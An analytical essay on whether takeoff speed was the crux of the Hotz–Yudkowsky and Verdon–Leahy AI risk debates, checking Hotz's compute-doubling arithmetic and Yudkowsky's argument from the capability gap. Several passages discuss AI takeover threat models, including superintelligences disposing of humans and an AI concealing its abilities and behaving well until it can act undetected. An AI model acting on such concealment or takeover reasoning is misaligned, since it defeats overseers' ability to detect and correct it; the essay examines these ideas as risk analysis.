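# Takeoff speed in the Hotz–Yudkowsky and Verdon–Leahy debates

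## The two debates and what "takeoff" means

George Hotz and Eliezer Yudkowsky held a long public debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence in August 2023. Guillaume Verdon and Connor Leahy held another, in a recording released in February 2024. Hotz and Verdon opposed slowing AI development, while Yudkowsky and Leahy advocated it.

If AI takes several decades to pass human ability, people can watch it happen, try things and correct mistakes, which they can't do if it takes a weekend. Someone who expects decades should then worry less than someone who expects a weekend, so the two sides may have disagreed about danger because they disagreed about speed. Was speed the crux of these debates, meaning a disputed point on which a person's conclusion depends?

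Viewers of the first debate found this hard to tell. Nine days afterwards, Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, complained that the two men never isolated their disagreements and estimated that the debate was 90% heat rather than light. Another viewer's post, *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, objected that they moved too quickly past the question of a sudden takeoff.

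### The speakers

George Hotz is a programmer and hacker who founded comma.ai, which sells driver-assistance hardware, and the tiny corp, which writes the machine-learning framework tinygrad and designs cheap computers for running AI models. In June 2023, two months before the debate, he told Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, that AI is not really going to kill us, though he allowed a decent chance that it kills 95% of us. He thought the threat came from the companies and governments that own the machines.

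Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which turned to the risks of AI in 2005, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. A year later, he and the economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, the predecessor of the forum LessWrong, where much of the commentary on both debates appeared. Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone if its development continues on the present course, and he has called for a halt.

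Guillaume Verdon is a physicist with a doctorate in quantum machine learning. He worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic to build physics-based hardware for generative AI. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* also introduces him as Beff Jezos, the online persona behind effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that favours faster technological growth and opposes restrictions on AI.

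Connor Leahy runs Conjecture, a company that works on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what its makers or humanity want. Earlier he co-founded EleutherAI, a group of researchers who build and study large language models. Machine Learning Street Talk, the podcast that hosted his debate, describes him in *Connor Leahy* as one of the most famous names in the alignment movement, and in its debate notes as the second-most famous AI doomer in the world.

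Hotz and Verdon both argued against slowing AI, but Hotz had declined the accelerationist label before his August 2023 debate. When his Latent Space interviewers brought up his criticism of e/acc, he replied that it is not serious, and that its adherents had noticed the news was lying to them and responded by complaining on Twitter. In a March 2023 conversation preserved in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon, one of e/acc's founders, recalled that the name began as a way to troll effective altruism, the movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible and takes AI risk seriously. His co-founder, bayeslord, described the two of them riffing at three or four in the morning to an audience of five or ten. Neither remark shows that their beliefs were insincere. Hotz spoke only for himself in the debate, so his arguments there do not represent e/acc's position.

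### The recordings and the notes

Hotz and Yudkowsky spoke for about 90 minutes on 15 August 2023, live on Twitter and YouTube. Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast hosted the event, moderated. The transcript excerpt in Glasp's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023) shows that he opened by promising to mostly stay out of the way. Hotz largely chose the topics. Patel disagreed with Yudkowsky on the central question. He had already interviewed Yudkowsky for four hours, and on that episode's page, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he wrote that he still thought doom unlikely.

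The Verdon–Leahy debate ran to nearly three hours and was released on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk on 3 February 2024. Here the questioning mostly went the other way, with Leahy asking Verdon what he believed. The chapters in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024) range from leaded gasoline and dangerous aliens to open-source fighter jets and the design of institutions. Timestamps differ between the two versions in circulation. The debate starts at 3:35 in the audio version and 8:44 in the video version, and the gap of about five minutes persists to the final chapter.

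Both recordings are public, and the second debate also has a transcript, interviews from before and after, and a map of its arguments. Machine Learning Street Talk credits the map to the Society Library. According to You Are Not So Smart's *YANSS 292* (2024), the organisation extracts claims, arguments and evidence from media and arranges them into databases for decision-makers.

The most detailed written account of the two events together comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who took timestamped notes on both. He sides largely with Yudkowsky and Leahy, and he judges the exchanges as he records them. In *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* he describes Verdon as three characters. He likes the first, tolerates the second and calls the third, the one on Twitter, "a lying, trolling, raging" person. He also says that this third character did not appear in the debate, that the moderator was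 fair, and that his own picture of the world is remarkably close to both speakers'. He refers readers to the transcript as well. His notes seem reliable on what came up and when, less reliable on exact wording, and least reliable on who won an exchange.

*George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*, a LessWrong post, is a partial counterweight for the Hotz debate. Its writer transcribed Yudkowsky's closing argument by hand and is friendlier to Hotz, but the post has its own bias. It first summarised the closing as saying that aligning a superintelligent AI is as impossible as perpetual motion. The writer changed the wording after a commenter objected that Yudkowsky has said many times that alignment is merely hard. In the transcribed passage, Yudkowsky makes the more limited point that if none of the superintelligences in the world wants humans to live happily, no clever scheme for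 playing them off against each other will produce that result.

### Takeoff, and three questions about it

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, too short for society to react while it happens. A gradual takeoff takes years or decades and has visible intermediate stages. Both end in superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

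The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the design of AI and each improvement helps to produce the next. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, retells Yudkowsky's argument for how this could speed up progress. Engineers once doubled the density of transistors on a chip about every year and a half, a pace that depended on how much thinking people put into the problem. If minds running a million times faster took over the work, a year of thought would take 31 seconds, and the naive estimate for the next doubling would fall from eighteen months to under a minute. The estimate is naive because thinking is only one input. Somebody still has to build the factories, and at such speeds the other inputs would limit progress.

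"Foom" is Yudkowsky's informal word for a very fast takeoff driven by recursive self-improvement. It imitates the sound of something going up all at once. The word became a term in the field through his 2008 blog debate with Hanson, which his institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

Recursive self-improvement and foom are easy to confuse, but a person can accept one and doubt the other. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and the best-known defender of the gradual view, agrees that AI will help to build better AI and that growth will eventually run away. But he argues that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, so the feedback should appear early and be weak at first. Alexander reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

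People who argue about takeoff tend to merge three questions: when AI will reach a given level (the timeline), how long it will take to go from human level to superintelligence (the speed), and how far above humans it will end up (the gap).

A made-up example shows how they differ. In one world, AI matches a good human researcher in 2030 and takes thirty years to leave humans far behind. In another, AI doesn't reach that level until 2070, but then gains the same lead in three weeks. The first world has the earlier timeline, but the second has the faster takeoff. By 2071, the gap between AI and humans is the same in both. In a third world, AI goes from mediocre to slightly better than the best human in one afternoon and then stops improving. That jump is very quick, but the gap is tiny, so it would not count as a takeoff under the definition above.

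"It won't happen overnight" is about speed, and "it won't happen in my lifetime" is about the date. Neither is about how large the gap will be, so a person who fears the gap can accept both and remain just as frightened, at least for the people alive at the time.

Takeoff speed does affect what people could do about the danger. Astral Codex Ten explains the usual reasoning. In a gradual takeoff, people can see that something enormous is happening before it becomes catastrophic, so they have time to test AIs slightly below human level and win governments' support. The outcome then depends on competition among many companies and states, with no single actor in control. In a fast takeoff, people get little warning and must have alignment methods ready beforehand, without trial and error on the dangerous AI itself. One actor might control the whole process, which would be good only if that actor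 is wise.

### A definition with numbers in it

"Fast" and "gradual" are vague, and Christiano proposed a testable definition. In his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. He likewise expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

The doubling time of a quantity is the time it takes to become twice as large. A doubling time of T years corresponds to steady annual growth of 2^(1/T) − 1:

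| World output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the present pace) | about 3% |
| 4 years | about 19% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The word "completes" is needed because any year in which output doubles also ends a four-year stretch in which it at least doubled. The slower doubling must end before the faster one begins. If output grows from 100 to 200 over four years and reaches 400 in the fifth, the takeoff is slow. If it grows from 100 to 109 over three years and then doubles to 218 in the fourth, the takeoff is fast.

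A slow takeoff in this sense can still be alarming. In the first of those cases, world output quadruples in five years, but a change spread over half a century could also count as slow. Two people who both predict a "slow takeoff" may therefore be picturing very different futures.

Christiano also argued that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI has a large effect sooner if weaker AI transforms the economy before superintelligence arrives. In a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous. He said the large effect comes sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but people who hold the slow view usually expect that effect at a later date. Even in this exchange between two specialists, timelines had become confused with takeoff speed.

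Yudkowsky said he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling will come first. He expects economic growth to stay near 5% a year until everybody dies within seconds. Christiano's test measures output, and Yudkowsky thinks output could stay on trend while AI systems become more capable. For example, regulators can keep a working self-driving car off the road for years, and an AI that can design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if the rest of the delay is paperwork. An AI with hostile aims might also hide its abilities until it no longer needs to.

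How sudden a change looks also depends on what people measure. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a third-tier journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200 at the same rate of improvement, all of society changes.

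## Hotz's case for a slow rise of machine intelligence

In the first few minutes of the debate, Hotz conceded that recursive self-improvement is possible. He also accepted the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable AI could have almost any goal. People who dismiss Yudkowsky's worries often reject one of these two claims.

Hotz did not believe the narrower claim that an intelligence on a server farm could "go critical" and then kill everyone with diamond nanobots (microscopic machines built from carbon, atom by atom). A pile of uranium goes critical when each splitting atom sets off at least one more. Hotz called the claim about machine intelligence extraordinary and asked for extraordinary evidence.

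Yudkowsky had once defended something close to the view Hotz attacked. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes the definition he gave in his debate with Hanson. "Fast" meant weeks or hours, and the AI would soon produce technology that would take humans decades, probably including full-scale molecular nanotechnology. By August 2023, Yudkowsky no longer rested his case on this scenario. He still thought a superintelligence would use nanotechnology, but he was willing to leave it out of the argument for anyone who found it unbelievable, because he thought humanity would lose even if the AI didn't use it.

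Hotz expected AI to reach at least human level eventually, but he said there would be no superintelligence within ten years. He was less definite about when AI would surpass people at every task, including AI design and manipulation. He said this might happen within ten years, but fifty wouldn't surprise him. (*George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate* gives his range as 15 to 50 years.) The two statements are consistent only if superintelligence means something well beyond the best humans. He expected the slow part to be getting from AI that surpasses people at every task to superintelligence.

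### Search, data and nanobots

Hotz gave some of his reasons in the debate and the rest the next day, 16 August 2023, on his geohot blog. The main one is that a lot of thinking is search. Finding an encryption key, a program or a molecule means looking through a huge number of candidates for one that works, and even a smarter mind has to do that. Search and optimisation, he wrote, "are not magic, they are just hard". He had said much the same earlier that summer in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*, adding that he doesn't think P equals NP, which would mean that some problems have answers people can check quickly but have no quick way to find.

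Hotz's example was AES, the standard method of encrypting data. Its shortest keys are 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 of them. Hotz put the computing power of all the world's machines at 2 zettaflops, or 2 × 10^21 operations a second. If each operation tested one key, trying them all would take about 5 billion years. Hotz argued that since everyone accepts that a superintelligence couldn't crack AES, they should accept that it would also fail at other searches, such as designing diamond nanobots in one attempt.

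In the debate, Yudkowsky kept asking why the nanobot search should be that hard, and Hotz kept answering that it can't be done. Yudkowsky's question was fair, and AES is a poor guide to the answer. Cryptographers designed AES so that an attacker whose key has one wrong bit gets no hint that he is close, so even a very intelligent attacker has to guess. Most engineering problems give more feedback. An engineer learns something from a bridge design that is slightly too weak, and chemists can calculate a good deal about a molecule before anyone makes it. Hotz's argument required nanobots to be more like AES than like bridges, but he gave no reason to think they are.

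He also called self-replicating machines a pipe dream. Yudkowsky replied, "Bacteria." Hotz asked whether the AI was then going to use biology instead of silicon, and Yudkowsky said that of course it wouldn't stick with silicon. At one point Yudkowsky held up a copy of *Nanosystems*, Eric Drexler's 1992 book on the physics of molecular machinery. Hotz was thinking of robots that need microchips and therefore a chip factory. He made a similar point three years later, when his *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026) noted that a chip takes three months to make however clever its designer is. Bacteria prove that molecular machines can copy themselves and that a blind search found them, given a very long time, but not that a mind could design a new kind that works the first time, which was the step Hotz disputed most.

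Hotz also argued that an AI would have to wait for new experiments to get past human knowledge, and that experiments take time. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory. It didn't reason from first principles, and Hotz said nobody could solve quantum theory from first principles either. Yudkowsky answered that an AI doesn't need to solve quantum theory to kill people. He also pointed out that AlphaFold relied only on past data and needed no new experiments.

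AlphaFold probably helps Yudkowsky more than Hotz. If each link in a 100-link protein could sit in just three positions, the protein would have 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes, which is more than the number of 128-bit AES keys. By that count, protein folding looks harder than breaking AES, yet AlphaFold gets useful answers because proteins have regularities that a program can learn. Hotz is still partly right, because AlphaFold learned those regularities from decades of laboratory data, and no such data exists for working diamond nanobots.

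Hotz applied the same reasoning to software. Coq and Lean are formal languages in which a programmer can prove that code does what it should. People seldom write ordinary programs in them, and Hotz thinks this is because any mind, human or not, finds it harder to come up with a program in such a language. He concluded that even superintelligent programmers will write bugs, since one who writes none is working too slowly and will lose to competitors. If he is right, an AI that improves its own code will do it by trial, error and patching. Yudkowsky expected, by default, that AI of the present kind would scale until it could rewrite itself, though he was uncertain and said he no longer relied on the idea in argument.

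### Sixteen doublings

None of this shows how fast machine intelligence will rise, so Hotz turned to a count of computing power. In the 16 August post, he used it to argue that thinking machines will rise as slowly and predictably as "muscle machines" did.

Hotz started from a unit he called a person of compute, which he had defined in *A Person of Compute* (geohot, 2023) as 20 petaflops, or 2 × 10^16 arithmetic operations a second. In April 2023, that took 64 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which fill one rack and draw about 30 kilowatts. By that measure, eight billion people have 160,000 zettaflops, while the machines have 2. That is 80,000 times as much, so the machines' total must double a little over 16 times to match it (2^16 is 65,536).

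Hotz estimated the doubling time from yearly production, about 0.5 zettaflops. At that rate, the world needs four years to add another 2 zettaflops. Sixteen doublings of four years each take about 65 years, so the machines would catch up in the late 2080s.

There is a slip in this. Two zettaflops become four in four years if factories add the same 0.5 every year. But if they went on adding 0.5 for good, the machines would need 320,000 years to catch up. Hotz assumed that production keeps pace with the total in percentage terms, and then the total grows by 25% a year:

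doubling time = ln 2 / ln 1.25 ≈ 3.1 years

At that pace, the roughly sixteen doublings take just over 50 years, which moves the date to the mid-2070s. The correction shortens the wait by about fifteen years, but the takeoff is still gradual.

The figure of 2 zettaflops for global computing capacity looks reasonable. *Global computing capacity* cites an estimate by the research group AI Impacts of 0.2 to 1.5 zettaflops for the end of 2015, which it describes as out of date. The figure for the brain is much less certain. The same page reports estimates from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations a second, with a median of 10^18. Joe Carlsmith, who studied the question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to do tasks as well as a brain. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* gives an even lower figure, 10^14, as a very conservative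 upper bound. That is about the output of one gaming graphics card. A critic there objects that graphics chips handle brain-like circuits in a fundamentally different way from brains.

Here is Hotz's sum with each of these figures in place of his own:

| Operations a second for one brain | Doublings left | Years, at 4 per doubling | Years, at 3.1 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (*Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*) | 8.6 | 35 | 27 |
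| 10^15 (Open Philanthropy) | 12.0 | 48 | 37 |
| 2 × 10^16 (geohot) | 16.3 | 65 | 51 |
| 10^18 (median in *Global computing capacity*) | 21.9 | 88 | 68 |

The brain estimates in the table differ by a factor of 10,000, but the wait is a matter of decades for all of them. With exponential growth, the starting point affects the wait much less than the doubling time does, because halving the doubling time halves the wait. Hotz had used a shorter doubling time in April, when he estimated that the performance of graphics cards was doubling about every two years. If factories sold the same number of chips each year and chip performance kept improving at that pace, the machines would catch up in about 33 years.

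*Moore's Law*, a wiki page, quotes Yudkowsky's argument against equating the brain's processing power with what an AI will need. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will need 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much electricity. Machines use energy very differently from brains, and they'll use computation very differently too. This argument counts against any date read off the table, early or late.

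### An economy that doubles every two years

Hotz then moved from computing power to the economy. The human population grew fastest in the 1960s, when it was on course to double in about 35 years. Machines double every four years, which he rounded to ten times faster. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, doubling every 23 years. He concluded that as work passes to machines that double ten times faster than people, the economy will come to double every two years.

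Hotz got the factor of ten by comparing machines with the human population, so it doesn't belong in that last step, where he applied it to the economy. On his numbers, an economy that grew as fast as its machines would double every four years, or every 3.1 years with the correction above. That is growth of 19% or 25% a year, whereas doubling every two years requires 41%.

Still, Hotz welcomed growth of 41% a year. He called the resulting two-year doubling "a very human approachable number" and said it sounded awesome, whereas doubling every day would be scary. His point was that people could watch growth at this rate happen, but "slow" is an odd word for a 32-fold rise in output over ten years, when 3% annual growth would raise it by about a third.

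Hotz's forecast still counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, because output doubles within a four-year period and never doubles within one year. Christiano also expected output to double over eight years before it first doubled over two. Whether Hotz's forecast meets this test depends on how quickly machines take over the work. It does if annual growth climbs from 3% to 41% over a couple of decades, but not if growth jumps there in a year or two, because eight years at 3% add only 27% to output. Hotz said the handover would be slow, so his forecast and Christiano's are probably compatible. He didn't say at what doubling time, between two years and one day, growth becomes frightening.

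Hotz may also have underestimated how soon steady doubling exhausts resources. In the debate he guessed that AIs seeking raw materials would take about 1,000 years to get through the rest of the solar system and come back for the atoms in people. Yudkowsky replied that this is not how an exponential works. *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate* tries to check the guess by assuming that robots double their equipment every five years, from the 1.1 × 10^15 kilograms of material that humans use today to the 1.44 × 10^24 kilograms in the Moon, Mars, Mercury, Jupiter's moons and the asteroids. It arrives at 649 years. But that increase is only about 30 doublings, which would take about 150 years at five years each, or about 60 at Hotz's two-year pace. Commenters there point out that waste heat and the work of lifting matter off planets would slow this down. Even so, taking 1,000 years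 would mean growth of only about 2% a year, which is slower than the world economy grows today.

### The Landauer limit

Hotz also thought that hardware would soon reach physical limits on its improvement. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information at kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts allow about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Hotz claimed that the brain is fairly close to this limit, because evolution selected strongly for efficiency, and that silicon is 10 to 10,000 times away from it. If so, machines could never think using much less energy than people do.

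Yudkowsky put the brain about a factor of a million from the limit, because neurons signal by moving thousands of ions across their membranes and pumping them back, which takes far more energy than erasing a bit. The physicist Jared Kaplan, whom Carlsmith interviewed for Open Philanthropy, similarly thought the brain's real computation almost certainly falls many orders of magnitude below the Landauer bound. Hotz's own figures are also hard to reconcile with his claim. If 20 watts allow 7 × 10^21 erasures per second and the brain does 2 × 10^16 operations per second, there is enough energy for 350,000 erasures per operation.

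Jacob Cannell, a LessWrong writer who defends the near-limit view, thinks the operations really do take that much energy. He argues that a synapse does an analog multiplication, which takes orders of magnitude more energy than flipping a switch, and that wiring uses most of the energy anyway. In the discussion under *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to him, he agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation", since reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might get below them.

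Yudkowsky seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange, but the dispute matters little for takeoff. The Landauer limit caps how much thinking a machine can do per joule, but companies can buy more energy. A one-gigawatt data centre that only matched the brain's efficiency would have the capacity of 50 million brains.

### What the count leaves out

The biggest omission from the sixteen doublings is better algorithms. Hotz counted operations, but a task needs fewer operations as people find better methods. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much useful work. If hardware and efficiency each double every four years, useful capacity doubles every two, and the machines catch up in 33 years instead of 65. If efficiency doubles every year while hardware still doubles every four, they catch up in 13. Hotz has since come to see this as important. geohot's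 *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (2026) describes a massive amount of software as extremely unoptimised and calls what current hardware could do with far better software a powder keg.

Hotz's calculation leaves out some things that would strengthen his case. For instance, he didn't subtract old chips as they wore out. But it also leaves out recursive self-improvement, which he had granted at the start of the debate. His doubling time stays at four years throughout, even though by the end machines would be doing about half of all the thinking on Earth, some of it presumably about how to make better chips and algorithms.

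A constant doubling time gives exponential growth. If the doubling time shrinks as the total grows, growth can become hyperbolic, which means that on paper it reaches infinity at a finite date. If Hotz's first doubling took four years and each later one took half as long as the one before, all sixteen doublings would be over within eight years. Nobody in the debate predicted this, and both men agreed that growth wouldn't be strictly hyperbolic, though Yudkowsky thought it might come close in effect. Factories and shipping are good reasons to think that hardware can't keep halving its doubling time. They are weaker reasons to think the same of algorithms, because an AI can improve those using the chips it already has, although it still needs computing time to test its ideas.

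It is also unclear why the machines' total computing power would have to match humanity's before it mattered. Hotz said he didn't know whether people or machines work together better, and called it a wash. Yudkowsky accepted in the debate that humans have far more computing power in total, but he thought the comparison misleading because people combine their thinking so badly. Machines could also have far less computing power than humanity and still have enough for a large research programme. On Hotz's figures, the world's machines in 2023 already equalled 100,000 people. With a doubling every four years, they would equal about 11 million by 2050, little more than a tenth of one percent of humanity. If AI could outdo people at every task by then, as Hotz allowed, the equivalent of millions of people could work on improving AI, whereas very few of the eight billion humans do.

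Tom Davidson's model of takeoff, one of the more detailed ones, includes this feedback. According to *The AI explosion might never happen*, he expects AI to contribute to AI research, including training algorithms and chip design, somewhat before it contributes to the wider economy. He predicts that it will take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. *The AI explosion might never happen* is more conservative about both the effect of recursive self-improvement and takeoff speed in general.

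## Yudkowsky's case that danger does not depend on a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky's first reply to Hotz was that AI would be dangerous if it ended up far enough ahead of people, even if it got there more slowly than in the server-farm story. He asked Hotz how large a lead, in ability and speed of thought, would be enough to doom humanity.

Yudkowsky still expected something close to foom, but he thought humanity would lose even without it, so he saw little point in defending it. When Hotz tried to record an agreement that foom wouldn't happen, Yudkowsky said he had agreed only that it wasn't a crux.

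Hotz understandably heard this as a retreat. He had come to argue against a foom within ten years, and a debater who stops defending a claim has usually given it up. Yudkowsky had also set aside nanobots and self-rewriting AI because they were hard to believe. His earlier use of "FOOM" added to the confusion because it covered both how fast an AI improved and how far it surpassed everything else. In the debate with Hanson, as quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he had defined the term as meaning "way the hell smarter than anything else around". Hotz argued against the speed, but by 2023 Yudkowsky was basing his case on the size of the gap.

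### The argument from the gap

In steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. At some point, after a rise that may be fast or slow, some AI systems become far more capable than humans and than any AI on the humans' side.
2. None of these systems wants humans to survive.
3. Humans can't control or outplay systems that far ahead of them.
4. So humans lose.

No step says how long the rise takes. If it takes forty years, the gap at the end is the same.

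Yudkowsky argued that AIs wouldn't need to hate people to get rid of them. AIs that merely didn't care about people would still do it, because they could use the atoms or the energy for something else and because people left alone could build rival superintelligences. He expected the AIs to act when they calculated that they could win.

*summary of and thoughts on the hotz yudkowsky debate*, a LessWrong discussion, records an exchange in which Hotz asked whether humans would be dead if aliens showed up. Yudkowsky said that would depend on the aliens. He gave unknown aliens about a 5% chance of being nice, but had no doubt that they could kill everyone. Hotz agreed that intelligences billions of times smarter than humanity would mean trouble.

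Yudkowsky argues that it makes no difference to people on Earth whether the aliens took a century or a million years to develop their ships. But the comparison leaves out the chance to study earlier, weaker AI systems, which people would have during a gradual takeoff. When aliens land, people face the whole gap in capability at once, with no chance to have studied weaker aliens first.

### Kasparov, Stockfish and the sun

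Hotz thought humanity already lives with superintelligences, since corporations and governments can do things no single person can. Yudkowsky disagreed, because outsiders can often point out a corporation's mistakes. They then discussed a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, beat tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet.

Hotz said that with more practice the World would have beaten Kasparov easily. Yudkowsky answered that no group of humans, with any amount of practice, could beat the chess program Stockfish 15. Hotz may well be right about Kasparov, who was only somewhat better than the World team's best players. But the gap between Stockfish and humans is much larger, and Yudkowsky is surely right that adding more people doesn't help there.

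Chess also shows that people can be confident about an outcome without knowing how it will happen. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* cites Yudkowsky's claim that nobody can predict a superhuman chess program's moves, but anyone can predict that it will win. The writer complains that both men lost sight of this and spent much of their time guessing at a superintelligence's tactics.

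The example also suits Yudkowsky's argument because computers improved slowly at chess. They took decades to go from strong amateur to better than the best human, and people have no better chance of beating them now than if that progress had taken a week.

Chess players start with equal forces, but in a conflict with AI, humans would start with control of the power stations, factories and armies. A grandmaster who starts with an extra queen and has plenty of time should beat Stockfish. The chess example therefore supports the claim that numbers and practice can't close a large gap in skill, but it doesn't show how large the gap must be to overcome a starting advantage, or how much of that advantage humans would keep if they handed work to machines over several decades.

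Yudkowsky's other illustration dealt with the hope that friendly AI would protect people. Hotz had said that he would fight back with his own AI and with other humans. Yudkowsky compared humans to planets, helpful AIs to moons and hostile AIs to suns that work together, and said that no number of moons and planets adds up to a sun. In Yudkowsky's analogy, Hotz's plan fails if the defenders' AI is much weaker than the attackers'.

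Hotz disputed the idea that the suns would work together. He asked why the machines would all unite against humans when humans fight wars with one another. The two then argued about the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Hotz (2023), in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, was 99% sure that two complex AIs with limited time could never reach mutual cooperation. Yudkowsky's institute had shown that certain simple programs can cooperate if they can read each other's source code. Hotz answered that source code is the last thing he would show someone he was negotiating with.

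In *summary of and thoughts on the hotz yudkowsky debate*, one commenter suggests that AIs could get round this by each sending a short, readable program to negotiate for it while keeping its own code private. Another doubts that this would work, because neither side could be sure that the program it had inspected was the one actually running. The first commenter concedes that both sides would also need a reason to honour the result. Hotz's doubt is therefore reasonable, at least for perfect cooperation between strangers. But humans form alliances without this kind of verification, and AIs might do it better. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* points out that even if AIs couldn't cooperate with each other, that wouldn't make them friendly to humans, and a war between them would harm humans too.

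The picture also includes nothing between a moon and a sun in size. A gradual takeoff would produce AIs at every level of capability in between, and the most capable hostile AI would face others almost as capable. The outcome might then depend on which side those others took, and therefore on their goals.

### What he expected in 2021

In his 2021 written exchange with Christiano, two years before he debated Hotz, Yudkowsky argued that the danger does not depend on a fast takeoff. He also described the takeoff he expected, which was much more abrupt than his argument requires.

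Yudkowsky thought AI would cross a threshold, and compared this to the first nuclear pile. A pile's behaviour depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of new splittings each splitting atom causes. At a factor of 0.999, a chain that starts with one atom dies out after about 1,000 splittings on average. In an almost identical pile with a factor of 1.001, the average reaches about 22,000 splittings in the ten-thousandth generation and keeps growing. Yudkowsky accepted Christiano's point that mediocre self-improvement will come before great self-improvement, but he thought the interval between them might be a month, or even an hour.

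He drew his evidence that intelligence has such thresholds from evolution. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. Because AI companies are trying to make AI useful, he argued, they should find the valuable abilities early, in a weak form, and improve them gradually.

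This disagreement lay behind their different forecasts for the economy. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth until a sudden end. He thought there might be a strange period of three months or two years with "half-genius systems". Regulators still wouldn't let those systems build houses, but the AI that crossed the threshold wouldn't need anyone's permission.

Yudkowsky wasn't committed to a particular length of time, though. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress who took part in the exchange, recalled him saying that AI might go from below human ability to above it in two hours in the middle of a foom, or in a couple of years if it went more like the scaling-up of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. She noted that a couple of years was basically Christiano's own view. The two men still disagreed about what would come first, because Christiano thought that an AI able to foom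 in two years would appear years before one able to do it in two hours, so people would see the slower kind coming.

Yudkowsky said that if single AI projects began to cost more than $50 billion, observers should lean slightly towards Christiano's view over his own. He thought that spending of $10 trillion was perhaps 20 times more likely under Christiano's view than under his.

But he didn't think a slow takeoff would save anyone. He once made up a scenario in which an advanced language model persuades voters and politicians to open borders and allow more housing, world output doubles over four years, and nobody builds AI that can end the world until four years after that. This would satisfy Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, but Yudkowsky commented that "everyone still dies". He said much the same about a world in which many competing companies reach powerful AI through lots of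 small improvements. So he already held this view when he told Hotz that foom wasn't a crux.

Christiano partly agreed. He was more worried about AI than about engineered diseases because of the alignment problem, and he called that danger "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed". Although he did not expect a fast takeoff, he put the chance that he would find the state of alignment alarming near the end at about 50%. But he added that a fast takeoff makes it more useful to prepare in advance.

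### What extra time could change

That qualification is close to Hotz's best argument, which is that time matters because people can use it to solve alignment. Yudkowsky laughed and said it wouldn't go that slowly. He said he had seen the people working on the problem, and they were not going to solve it.

The remark about the researchers could be true at any speed, but "it won't go that slowly" is a claim about time. Yudkowsky's argument works without a takeoff lasting only days or months, but it requires AI to get far ahead before anyone learns to align it. Otherwise, his premise that none of the systems wants humans to survive may be false. By Hotz's count of computing power, with the arithmetic corrected, machines catch up with humanity in the mid-2070s. Yudkowsky would then have to say that alignment will stay unsolved for half a century, even though researchers would spend some of that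 time working on AI close to human level. It may, but he told Hotz that a superintelligence could solve alignment, so he doesn't think the problem is impossible. If it is only very hard, the amount of time available must eventually matter.

The relevant time runs from today until the gap opens, including the years before takeoff begins, so a late, fast takeoff could leave more time than an early, slow one. But a year during takeoff is probably more useful than a year before it, because researchers would have nearly dangerous systems to experiment on.

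Yudkowsky had reasons to expect people to waste the extra time a slow takeoff would give them, and he gave most of them in 2021. He argued that studying a weaker AI may be misleading. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to behave well until it could hide everything, and then it would have reason to act. If its developers did notice something wrong and stopped, a competitor would carry on. He also didn't expect visible danger to produce a sensible response. Covid came in fairly predictable waves, and governments still didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once the rich countries had most of their doses.

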